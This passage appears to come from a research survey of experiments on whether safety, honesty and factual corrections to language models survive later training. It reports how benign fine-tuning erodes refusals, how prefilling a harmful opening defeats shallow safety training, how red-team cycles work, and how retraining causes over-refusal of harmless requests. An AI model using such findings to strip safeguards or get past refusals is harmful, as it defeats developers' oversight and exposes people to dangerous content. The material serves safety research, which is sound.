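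The longest sequence in these studies is 200 times longer. In *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made two million edits to each of four models, in groups of 100. The edited models correctly answered 81 to 83% of the edited questions and 76 to 79% of reworded ones. The last group was only one in 20,000 of the edits, so if the test covered all edits equally, nearly all the correct answers were about earlier edits. But the edits were true statements from Wikidata, and the models may already have known some of them.

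UltraEdit rescales the activations and gradients for each edit using their running average and spread over all the edits so far. In tests with 20,000 edits, accuracy on the edited questions averaged 84.5%, but it fell to 1.1% when the researchers stopped updating the averages. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that with this kind of rescaling, early edits can make later ones more stable.

The effect of two million edits on the rest of the model is less clear. Gu and colleagues found almost no loss on four general tests after 20,000 edits, but they did not run those tests after the full sequence. They did test unrelated facts at that point, and the models got 76 to 78% of them right. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) explains that both checks matter because protecting everything requires more and more constraints, and relaxing them can harm either the earlier edits or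 the model's general ability.

Sequential edits can also look much less durable under a harder test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well models edited with a method called RoSE follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. RoSE was not designed for long sequences, so this does not contradict the results for thousands of edits, but it shows that a correct answer to the original prompt can be a poor measure of durability. All these edits also concern isolated facts, so they are weak evidence about corrections of broad behaviour such as refusal or honesty.

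## Experiments that train one behaviour after another

A few studies have trained broad behaviours, such as harmlessness and honesty, one after another and then retested the earlier behaviours. These studies most closely resemble how a developer corrects a language model in rounds.

### Four pairs of behaviours in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four pairs of behaviours, each in both orders. The worst of the eight sequences was helpfulness followed by harmlessness, in which the model lost about two thirds of its improvement in helpfulness.

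The pairs came from four public data sets of ranked answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two behaviours, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal. HelpSteer2 supplied pairs for verbosity (giving more detail) and coherence, and UltraFeedback supplied pairs for following instructions and honesty. Each round was one pass of DPO with LoRA over at most 9,000 pairs, and the second round included none of the pairs from the first.

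The scores are accuracies on pairs kept out of training, where 50% means no net change from the original model:

| Data set and behaviour tested | Own round only | Own round, then the other | The other round, then its own | The other round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 41.1% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% | 51.2% |
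| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% | 51.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback, instructions | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 84.3% |

On UltraFeedback, the second round of training improved the behaviour trained first, in either order. But training on honesty alone raised instruction following to 85.8%, slightly more than training on instruction following did. Training on the two sets evidently has much the same effect, so this is weak evidence about how corrections that differ affect each other. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%, well below where the model started.

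A developer can't check whether a new correction will damage an old one by trying it on a model that never had the old one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training hardly changed the original model's helpfulness score of 51.4%, but in a model that had already learned helpfulness, it removed 57% of the improvement. Verbosity training affected coherence in much the same way.

Later training seems to remove less of a behaviour that the model had learned strongly. Behaviours that scored below 70% after their own round of training lost between a third and two thirds of their improvement, while those above 80% lost at most a sixth. Harmlessness was in the lower group on HH-RLHF and the higher group on PKU-SafeRLHF, with average margins of 0.9 and 14.1 after its own round. Later helpfulness training removed a third of the improvement in harmlessness accuracy on HH-RLHF and none on PKU-SafeRLHF. However,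 the datasets also differed in that the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness set were mostly harmless too, and training on them alone raised harmlessness to 73.5%.

These scores measure how a model ranks two answers that somebody else wrote, not how often it would write a harmful or unhelpful answer itself. Bhandari and colleagues also ran each sequence only once, on one model, and stopped after two rounds.

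### Which answers lost most

To see where the losses occurred, Bhandari and colleagues calculated a margin for each pair of answers, using the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) so that long answers did not dominate. They sorted the pairs by their margins after the first round, split them into quarters and measured how far the margins in each quarter moved in the second round.

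When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the average margin fell most, by 0.093, in the quarter of pairs with the highest margins. It fell by 0.044 and 0.030 in the two middle quarters and did not change in the lowest. In the reverse order, the two lowest quarters lost about 0.025 each and the others hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the highest quarter gained most, by 0.8 in one order and 1.0 in the other.

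So later rounds of training do not consistently weaken either the weakest or the strongest preferences most. The heavy loss in the top quarter may also be less serious than it looks. A pair with a large margin can lose much of it without the preference reversing, and some pairs reach the top quarter partly by chance in one training run, so their margins would tend to shrink after any further training.

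Averages hid losses even where the second round helped. In each UltraFeedback sequence, about a fifth of the pairs did not gain margin. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin relative to the original model rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during harmlessness training, while accuracy fell by ten points. To see how this can happen, suppose ten pairs all have a margin of 0.6, and a later round moves six of them to 3 and four to −1. The average rises to 1.4, but four of the ten preferences are now the wrong way round.

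### Why gradients at right angles do not prevent forgetting

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the losses occurred because the second round's gradients pointed directly against the first behaviour. Five to eight times during each second round, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the first behaviour's loss on a fixed batch of pairs. The average cosine between the two stayed near zero, ranging from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight sequences.

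This makes it unlikely that the second round was mainly working in direct opposition to the first. But the cosine was also similar whether the earlier behaviour was forgotten or improved. It averaged −0.007 when helpfulness lost two thirds of its improvement and −0.001 when the margin for honesty more than doubled.

A cosine of −0.007 may not be negligible, either. The LoRA addition had 83.9 million trainable weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude (1/√83,900,000), so the usual scale from −1 to 1 is a poor guide to what counts as small here. Real gradients are not random directions, though, so this comparison does not prove that −0.007 reflects a real conflict.

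Even a cosine of exactly zero at every step would allow a loss to build up. Suppose that the loss on an old behaviour is half the squared distance from its best weights, and that the model starts at those weights. It then takes 281 steps, about as many as in each HH-RLHF round. Each step has length 0.1 and is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The gradient of the old loss always lies along the line from the starting point to the current weights, so every new step is at right angles to that gradient too. The inner-product formula therefore predicts no change at any step. But by Pythagoras, each step adds 0.01 to the squared distance:

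squared distance after 281 steps = 281 × 0.1² = 2.81

old loss = 2.81 / 2 ≈ 1.4

A model with two weights would run out of such directions after two steps, but one with 83.9 million has enough for all 281. The formula fails because it leaves out the curvature of the loss. Su and Zhang ran into a related problem in practice when their forecasts of forgetting failed.

A cosine near zero can also be misleading, because the gradient for a batch averages the effects on many pairs. A step can raise some margins and lower others, and the pairs whose margins fall may still flip.

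Bhandari and colleagues also compared the weights directly. The second round moved the LoRA weights by 4.5 to 16.1% of their total length, at almost exactly 90° to the weights left by the first round. The researchers conclude that later training moves the weights sideways instead of reversing the earlier round.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of that length probably comes from random starting values. LoRA normally starts with small random numbers in one of its two thin matrices and zeros in the other. With the standard settings, an addition of this size would have a length of about 48.9 before any training, and the reported lengths after the first round are 48.8 to 49.4. If both rounds moved the weights equally far in the sequence from helpfulness to harmlessness, a second round that exactly reversed the first would have produced an angle of about 95°, compared with the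 measured 90.4°. The measurement is evidence against a complete reversal, but a partial one could easily go undetected.

Bhandari and colleagues think the losses came from indirect effects, such as drift, an imbalance in the strength of the two training signals, or the absence of the old examples. They call their evidence suggestive because they measured gradients only for the LoRA weights and on one fixed batch.

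### A safety repair and a disclosure repair

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) studies two repairs to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. A first round of SFT taught the model a shorter, plainer style of Korean. The safety repair then used DPO to teach it to abstain when a question invites a social stereotype and the text does not contain the answer. The disclosure repair used SFT to teach it to include required warnings when it discusses investments, such as that an investor may lose the principal.

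Han measured abstention on 8,139 unanswerable questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. Han measured disclosure with a program that searched the answers to 48 prompts for the required wording.

| Rounds of training | Abstains when it should | Required warnings included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.41% | 27.6% |
| Style | 80.10% | 6.1% |
| Style, safety | 92.80% | not measured |
| Style, disclosure | 87.82% | 94.5% |
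| Style, safety, disclosure | 91.79% | 95.6% |
| Style, disclosure, safety | 96.98% | 89.3% |

Both repairs largely persisted. Abstention fell by about one percentage point after the disclosure repair. On the questions that both models answered in a readable form, it fell by 0.68 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 1.41, so there may have been no loss. Changing the order of the answer options moved the safety model's abstention rate between 92.60% and 93.16%, a range not much smaller than the 0.68-point fall.

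The loss of disclosure is better established. When the safety repair came second, the share of required warnings the model included was 5.3 points lower, with an interval from 1.2 to 9.6. Measured by a second program that accepts looser wording, the drop was 3.3 points, but the interval includes zero. The 5.3-point drop is only about 6% of the gain from the disclosure repair.

The style round did far more damage, cutting the share of required warnings from 27.6% to 6.1%. It also shortened the typical answer from at least 1,329 characters to 152. To test whether brevity explained the loss, Han asked the original model and the style model for answers of the same length. The gap of about 22 points shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and was too small to detect at 100 and 200. Shorter answers are therefore enough to reproduce most of the loss, although this does not prove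 that they caused it. Brevity does not force a model to omit the warnings, since the disclosure repair restored them in answers that were still short. (The original model's warnings were an existing habit, not a correction from an earlier round in this experiment.)

The clearest reversal of an earlier improvement was in how often answers contained fragments of non-Korean script, which neither repair was meant to change. The original model's rate was 9.1%. The style round, whose training data Han had filtered to exclude such fragments, lowered it to 4.9%, and the safety round then raised it to 20.7%. Simplified Chinese accounted for the whole increase. Han writes that the disclosure repair fixed this, but the low figure behind that claim comes from a model that never had the safety round.

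The results are provisional for several reasons. The final models from the two orders differed by 4.8 points in how often they gave a stereotyped answer, a clear difference given that repeating the safety round with other random seeds produced a spread of 1.5 to 1.9 points. But Han trained each order only once, so the experiment can't establish that order was the cause. Han also could not confirm which model produced the answers in the disclosure tests, because the software recorded the name of the requested model without checking which one replied. Nobody has compared the two detection programs with human judgements.

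### The effect of order

In Han's experiment, each repair scored higher when it came last. The same was true of six of the eight behaviours that Bhandari and colleagues tested. The exception was harmlessness, on both data sets that included it. But reversing the order changed final scores in their study by at most four points, and mostly by less than three. With one run each and at most 1,000 test pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance.

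Helpfulness on HH-RLHF reached 66.1% when trained alone, 57.8% when trained after harmlessness and 55.4% when trained before it. Most of the shortfall therefore appeared in either order. A developer who saw only the helpfulness-first sequence might blame forgetting for the whole loss, but when harmlessness training came first, it also left the model with a lower level of helpfulness to build on. Bhandari and colleagues did not train on both sets together, so their results do not show whether the model could have done well at both.

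*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes a more controlled test of order, in which models trained on exactly the same examples from two sources, in both orders. The researchers had already measured how much each source helped or harmed performance on a target test, and they predicted that accuracy would be higher when the more useful source came last. This did not hold in general across 99 training runs, so knowing which data help a behaviour is evidently not enough to choose the best order. In one case, however, putting one source last gave a score 7.75 points higher than shuffling the two together. With three runs for each order, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about two points or more.

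### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Developers often red-team a model, which means searching for prompts that make it misbehave. They then train the model on what they found and search again. If the number of failures falls, the earlier fixes may have lasted, or each round of training may have fixed more failures than it brought back.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, imitated this cycle with 15 known types of attack. They divided them into three groups and added one group in each of three rounds. One version of each model used SFT with LoRA to learn safe responses, and another used DPO on all the weights. With LoRA, the share of attacks that succeeded on one outside test fell as follows:

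| Model | Start | 1st round | 2nd round | 3rd round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.1% | 32.6% | 21.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

Results on two other safety tests also improved in every round. But Mou and colleagues did not retest the first group of attacks separately after the second and third rounds, so gains against new attacks could have hidden losses against old ones. They write that they added the groups "incrementally", which leaves it unclear whether the earlier examples stayed in the training data.

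Mou and colleagues did find a loss of general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 54.5% to 44.7% over the three rounds with DPO on all the weights, but only to 53.7% with LoRA and SFT. These two runs differ in both the training method and the weights trained, but one-round tests of all four combinations suggest that training all the weights caused the larger drop. When Llama trained only on safety data, updating all the weights lowered its MMLU score to 9% with SFT and 12% with DPO, while with LoRA the score stayed above 53% in both cases. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped choosing an option on many questions. When Mou and colleagues read the answers of such models, they often found refusals of harmless requests.

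In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used one language model to invent attacks and trained another to refuse them, for two rounds. They retested six known types of attack after each round. Before training, these attacks succeeded against the defending model 12.5% of the time on average, mostly because one type succeeded 68.5% of the time. (The paper gives 15.0%, which is the total divided by five instead of six.) The average fell to 0.2% after the first round and to zero after the second.

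The researchers started each round again from the original model, specifically to reduce forgetting. They trained it on the successful attacks they had collected, together with examples of helpful answers. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem if a developer has the resources to repeat the training. But because no round continued training the previous round's model, the results are not evidence that a correction survives later training.

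The results also show that a model can pass every old test and still have new weaknesses. The attacking model's success rate fell from 73% to 4% after the first repair, rose to 9% as the attacker improved, and fell only to 7% after the second repair. An attack from outside the training programme still succeeded 96% of the time after the first repair and 38% after the second. The average score on eleven tests of general ability hardly changed, but the GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

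*ARES* (2026) reports a similar search for new failures after a single repair of both the language model and the reward model that scores its answers. The share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This measures how hard the remaining failures are to find, not whether every original failure stayed fixed. There was also no later round of repair that could have undone the first. The researchers warn that trying to remove the last few failures usually makes a model refuse too much.

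### Six behaviours in sequence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, ran a longer sequence and retested every earlier behaviour. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through six data sets, using SFT and then DPO on each. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the final answers against reference answers. The rows follow the order of training:

| Behaviour | Trained alone | All six together | In sequence | In sequence, with replay | LifeAlign |
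|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 52.7 | 52.9 | 34.7 | 49.8 | 50.6 |
| Answers like a human expert's | 53.1 | 56.4 | 37.7 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| Harmlessness | 45.8 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 47.9 | 54.4 |
| Helpfulness | 55.1 | 54.0 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 46.5 |
| Safety | 52.9 | 60.1 | 43.1 | 47.0 | 64.7 |
| Truthfulness | 69.5 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 73.4 |

Only plain sequential training kept no old data. Its backward transfer was −9.2 points by these grades and −13.4 when averaged with two measures of word overlap between the model's answers and the references. The model could do much better on the same data, because training on all six sets together gave good scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. (The scores in the "in sequence" column average 44.5, but the paper's summary gives 39.7, so at least one figure for this method is wrong.)

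Harmlessness survived the three later rounds better than helpfulness survived two. One of those later rounds was more safety training, which may have reinforced harmlessness while reducing helpfulness, as in HH-RLHF. Replay protected the first two behaviours well, but left helpfulness no better than training without replay did. Testing only harmlessness would not have revealed the loss of helpfulness.

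Some of the measured loss could again be a change of style. The last round used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and its reference answers are usually short. If a model has just learned to answer briefly, its answers will share fewer words with long reference answers on other subjects. The grades from DeepSeek-V3, which are less sensitive to style, fell by less.

LifeAlign combines replay with two other changes. DPO uses a probability p that the model ranks a pair correctly, and its loss is −log p. LifeAlign multiplies this by (1 − p)²:

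new loss = −(1 − p)² × log p

The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.9, so pairs the model has already learned have little influence on the weights. After each round, LifeAlign also removes small components of the change in the weights, then halves the part of the change that lies along directions used in earlier rounds. This resembles orthogonal gradient descent, but it acts once per round instead of at every step, and it keeps half of the overlapping part.

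Backward transfer in the grades was −7.0 with neither change, −4.5 with the new loss alone, 0.0 with the adjustment of the weights alone and +1.3 with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the weights, which limits movement along directions from earlier rounds. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the six behaviours, LifeAlign's backward transfer was still slightly positive, at +0.5, and replay's was −3.4, up from −6.7 in the original order. LifeAlign did not fully prevent forgetting on Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, where its backward transfer was −1.7, compared with −3.5 for replay.

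## Experiments on safety training followed by unrelated fine-tuning

In Han's experiment on a Korean model, the round that removed the most investment warnings was style training unrelated to investments. Refusals can disappear in the same way. After a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, companies often fine-tune it for their own purposes, such as writing code or summarising documents. The new data contain nothing harmful, but the model may then answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

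### Refusals lost to ordinary instruction data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each run made one pass through the data. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the shares that got the most harmful grade:

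| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

In both models, fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than other refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made this weakening worse. More passes through the data did not always do so, and Qi and colleagues suspect that overtrained models also get worse at answering harmful requests. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore reflect either refusals or poor answers.

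The researchers suggested that the model may have forgotten its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may have worked against harmlessness. Their experiment does not separate these two causes, and Alpaca and Dolly are poorly suited to doing so because their examples show a model doing what the user asks.

### Safety training before and after other tasks

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, compared both orders. They started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on one safety task and one ordinary task, with 2,261 examples of each. The safety tasks were:

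- ToxiGen, in which the model labels statements about social groups as toxic or not
- BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes
- SaFeRDialogues, in which the model responds to someone who objects to an unsafe remark

The ordinary tasks were school science (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions (CQA and CQA2). The table gives the percentage points that each pair lost on whichever task came first:

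| Pair of tasks | Ordinary task first: its loss | Safety task first: its loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC and BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC and SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CQA and ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CQA and BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CQA and SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CQA2 and ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CQA2 and BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CQA2 and SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

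Scores fell more on the safety task than on the ordinary task in all nine pairs, by an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. But some of the ordinary tasks had little room to fall. CQA2 has only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and the model scored just 61% straight after learning it. ToxiGen training cut that to 52%. In the other order, CQA2 training cut the ToxiGen score from 91% to 53%, which is also close to guessing. Each task lost most of its lead over chance, although the drop was 9 points for CQA2 and 38 for ToxiGen.

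Scores on the safety tasks also fell most after training on tasks that resembled them. ToxiGen, which has two labels, dropped most after CQA2, which has yes-or-no answers. BBQ dropped most after ARC and CQA, where every question has a definite answer among several options. In half of the BBQ training questions, the right answer is "unknown". If the test had the same balance, a model that always chose a definite answer could score at most about 50%. The scores after ARC and CQA were 55% and 51%, so the later round may have taught the model never to answer "unknown". This would be a case of similar inputs with conflicting answers, even though ARC and CQA have nothing to do with prejudice.

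Ung and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the curvature of the loss. When a round of training ends near a minimum, then to a good approximation

increase in old loss ≤ ½ × largest curvature × (length of the later weight change)²

The largest curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in its most sensitive direction. It was much larger for ToxiGen and BBQ than for the ordinary tasks, and it explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. But that figure comes from only six tasks, and the researchers estimated each curvature from 50 training examples.

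None of the three safety tasks checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Ung and colleagues avoided a chat model because its refusals could have interfered with their measurements.

### Losses that fall on particular groups

Training on ARC, CQA and CQA2 lowered the average ToxiGen score by 6.9, 4.0 and 38.1 points respectively, but the losses varied widely among the 13 groups that the statements describe. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims in all three cases, by 14.3, 8.8 and 48.1 points. The losses on statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were always among the five largest.

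The same group came last all three times, which would rarely happen by chance. The most likely reason is that the model's judgements about some groups were already fragile after the ToxiGen round, like the individual answers that were easily disrupted in Jin and Ren's experiments. The pattern was less regular on BBQ, where questions about age and disability were among the four worst-affected of nine categories each time.

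### Three tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested refusals directly over three rounds of fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks from TRACE: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each round used 5,000 examples, and they tried all six task orders. After every round they sent each model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, and another language model judged whether it had complied.

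Before any of this training, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the requests and Llama with 5.8%. The table shows how often they complied afterwards:

| Order of tasks | Mistral, 1st round | 2nd | 3rd | Llama, 1st round | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, German | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
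| German, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| German, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, German, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Science, code, German | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Every sequence ended with a higher rate of unsafe answers than it started with, averaging 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Llama's rate rose by more percentage points, but Mistral started with fewer safe answers and lost a larger share of them, about 35% compared with about 29% for Llama.

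On Llama, most of the damage came from a single round of training on code or German, and the second round often added little. A task's effect depended on what came before it. Science training raised Llama's compliance by less than five points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points when it came last. For both models, the two orders that ended with science did the most damage.

Ending with code had the opposite effect, lowering compliance by 2.5 to 15 points in all four sequences that ended that way. The refusals probably did not come back. Llama originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous. In the first, third and fifth orders in the table, that rate ended within about four points of 11%, although compliance with harmful requests ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. After code training, a model may refuse no more often than the others but write answers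 that the judge does not count as harmful.

The sharp drop in unwanted refusals also suggests that Llama lost a general tendency to refuse, not just its refusals of dangerous requests. That would be an improvement for some users, but Llama had initially refused only 4.8% of harmless requests on an easier test, so there was little over-refusal to fix.

The models hardly forgot the three tasks themselves. Their average performance on the earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points, so a company that retested only those tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong.

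Replay prevented the loss of refusals but also increased refusals of harmless requests. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 examples of suitable refusals and helpful answers into every round of fine-tuning, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests ended an average of 51.1 points below its starting level, while its refusals of harmless requests rose by 53.4 points.

The damage also occurred when every round used the same kind of data. Three rounds of code alone, 5,000 examples in total, raised compliance by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. The researchers also repeated one order with three random seeds, and the results varied far less than they did between orders. The loss differs greatly between models, though. Compliance on Google's Gemma-2-9B rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the same six orders.

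### The first few words of an answer

One explanation for these losses is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, start from the fact that a model writes one token at a time:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose the second factor is 0.9. Safety training can make the harmful answer very rare by cutting the first factor to 0.001 without changing the second. If a later round of training raises the first factor to 0.5, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.0009 to 0.45.

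There is good evidence that safety training in real models mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher on the first few tokens of a harmful answer than on later ones.

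Qi and colleagues (2024) then tested whether protecting those tokens would protect the refusals. During fine-tuning on a new task, they multiplied the gradient for each token by

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(βd))

Here d is how far training has raised the token's log-probability above its value in the safety-trained model, and β sets the strength of the protection. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as d grows. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When d is 1, the weight is 0.24 for the second to fifth tokens but still 0.95 for later ones, so the model can keep learning the rest of the answer.

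These are the shares of harmful requests that each model answered after training. Llama started at 1.5% and Gemma-1.1-7B at 1.8%.

| New task | Llama, ordinary SFT | Llama, first tokens protected | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, first tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

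On Llama, the protection prevented most of the loss and lowered performance on the new task by at most 4.3 points. Gemma lost almost nothing, even though it began 97% of its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable" and the effect of its safety training was also strongest on the first few tokens. A change confined to the opening of an answer may make refusals easy to lose, but some other factor must determine whether a given round of training removes them.

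Safety training can be less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

### Stock refusals and natural ones

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of refusals after fine-tuning to how the refusals are worded. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", a stock phrase that barely depends on the request and is unlike most of what the model writes. The researchers argue that a model learns such a phrase as an isolated pattern, which is easy to fit and easy to overwrite.

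To test the first half of this claim, they measured gradients on the pretrained Llama-3-8B for four harmful requests. The output layer's gradient had a norm of 58.56 for a fixed refusal and 54.37 for a fixed, unrelated sentence, but only 7.34 for natural responses written separately for each request. So the model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn any arbitrary string. But a gradient at the start of training measures only how strongly the first step changes the weights, so it doesn't show how easily a later round can undo the result. Zhang and colleagues add that the measurement cannot separate the effects of an answer's length, its link to the request and its initial probability under the model.

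They tested forgetting more directly by training three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. For the harmful requests, they used either stock refusals or natural responses that explained the problem and offered an alternative. They then trained each model on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The last column below divides the rise in harmful answers by the share of safe answers before the second round:

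| Model and type of refusal | Harmful answers after safety training | After harmless training | Safe answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B, natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B, stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 39% |

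After harmless fine-tuning, all three models were safer when their safety training had used natural responses rather than stock refusals. On Qwen, this was because the natural version had started 20 points safer. Its harmful rate then rose by about 30 points, compared with about 26 for the stock version. The natural versions lost a smaller share of their initial safe answers on every model, but that share was still between 39% and 67%. Stock wording can therefore be only part of the reason safety training is so easy to undo.

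Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on a third kind of target, the unedited answers of its own instruction-tuned version, which often open with a stock phrase. The harmful rate then rose by only 17 points in the second round, from 46.5% to 63.8%, the smallest increase of the three. The probability a model already assigns to an answer may therefore matter more than how varied the answers are. Targets to which the original model assigned higher probability also tended to last better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the researchers pooled all the models and methods.

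Zhang and colleagues also combined their targets with a method from Qi and colleagues (2024), which trains a model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer. When the targets were natural responses, adding this method led all three models to give more harmful answers after the unrelated fine-tuning than natural responses alone did, partly because the models were already less safe before it. With stock refusals, adding the method changed the final rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points. Qi and colleagues had found that their method reduced how much safety Llama-2-7B-Chat lost during harmless fine-tuning. That model had already been through Meta's full safety training, while Zhang and colleagues started from pretrained models, so the method may need a model that already refuses strongly.

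Some models that refuse harmful requests almost perfectly after safety training still lose most of that behavior in later fine-tuning. After DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to less than 0.1% of test requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised that to 75.4%, or to 71.3% when Zhang and colleagues had chosen more natural answers for the DPO pairs. Strongly learned preferences lasted better in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, which tested how models ranked given answers rather than what they wrote.

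### Which harmless examples do the most damage

The harm is not spread evenly over the new data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, calculated the length of the gradient for each of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, then trained models on different selections of 3,000. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

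| Examples used for training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were typically short-answer tasks, such as classification, for which the safety-trained model would have given a longer answer. This may be why summaries and database queries damaged Llama-2's refusals much more than school maths, where the answers include the working. It also fits the limit behind FINCH, under which a step can do more damage when the loss is high.

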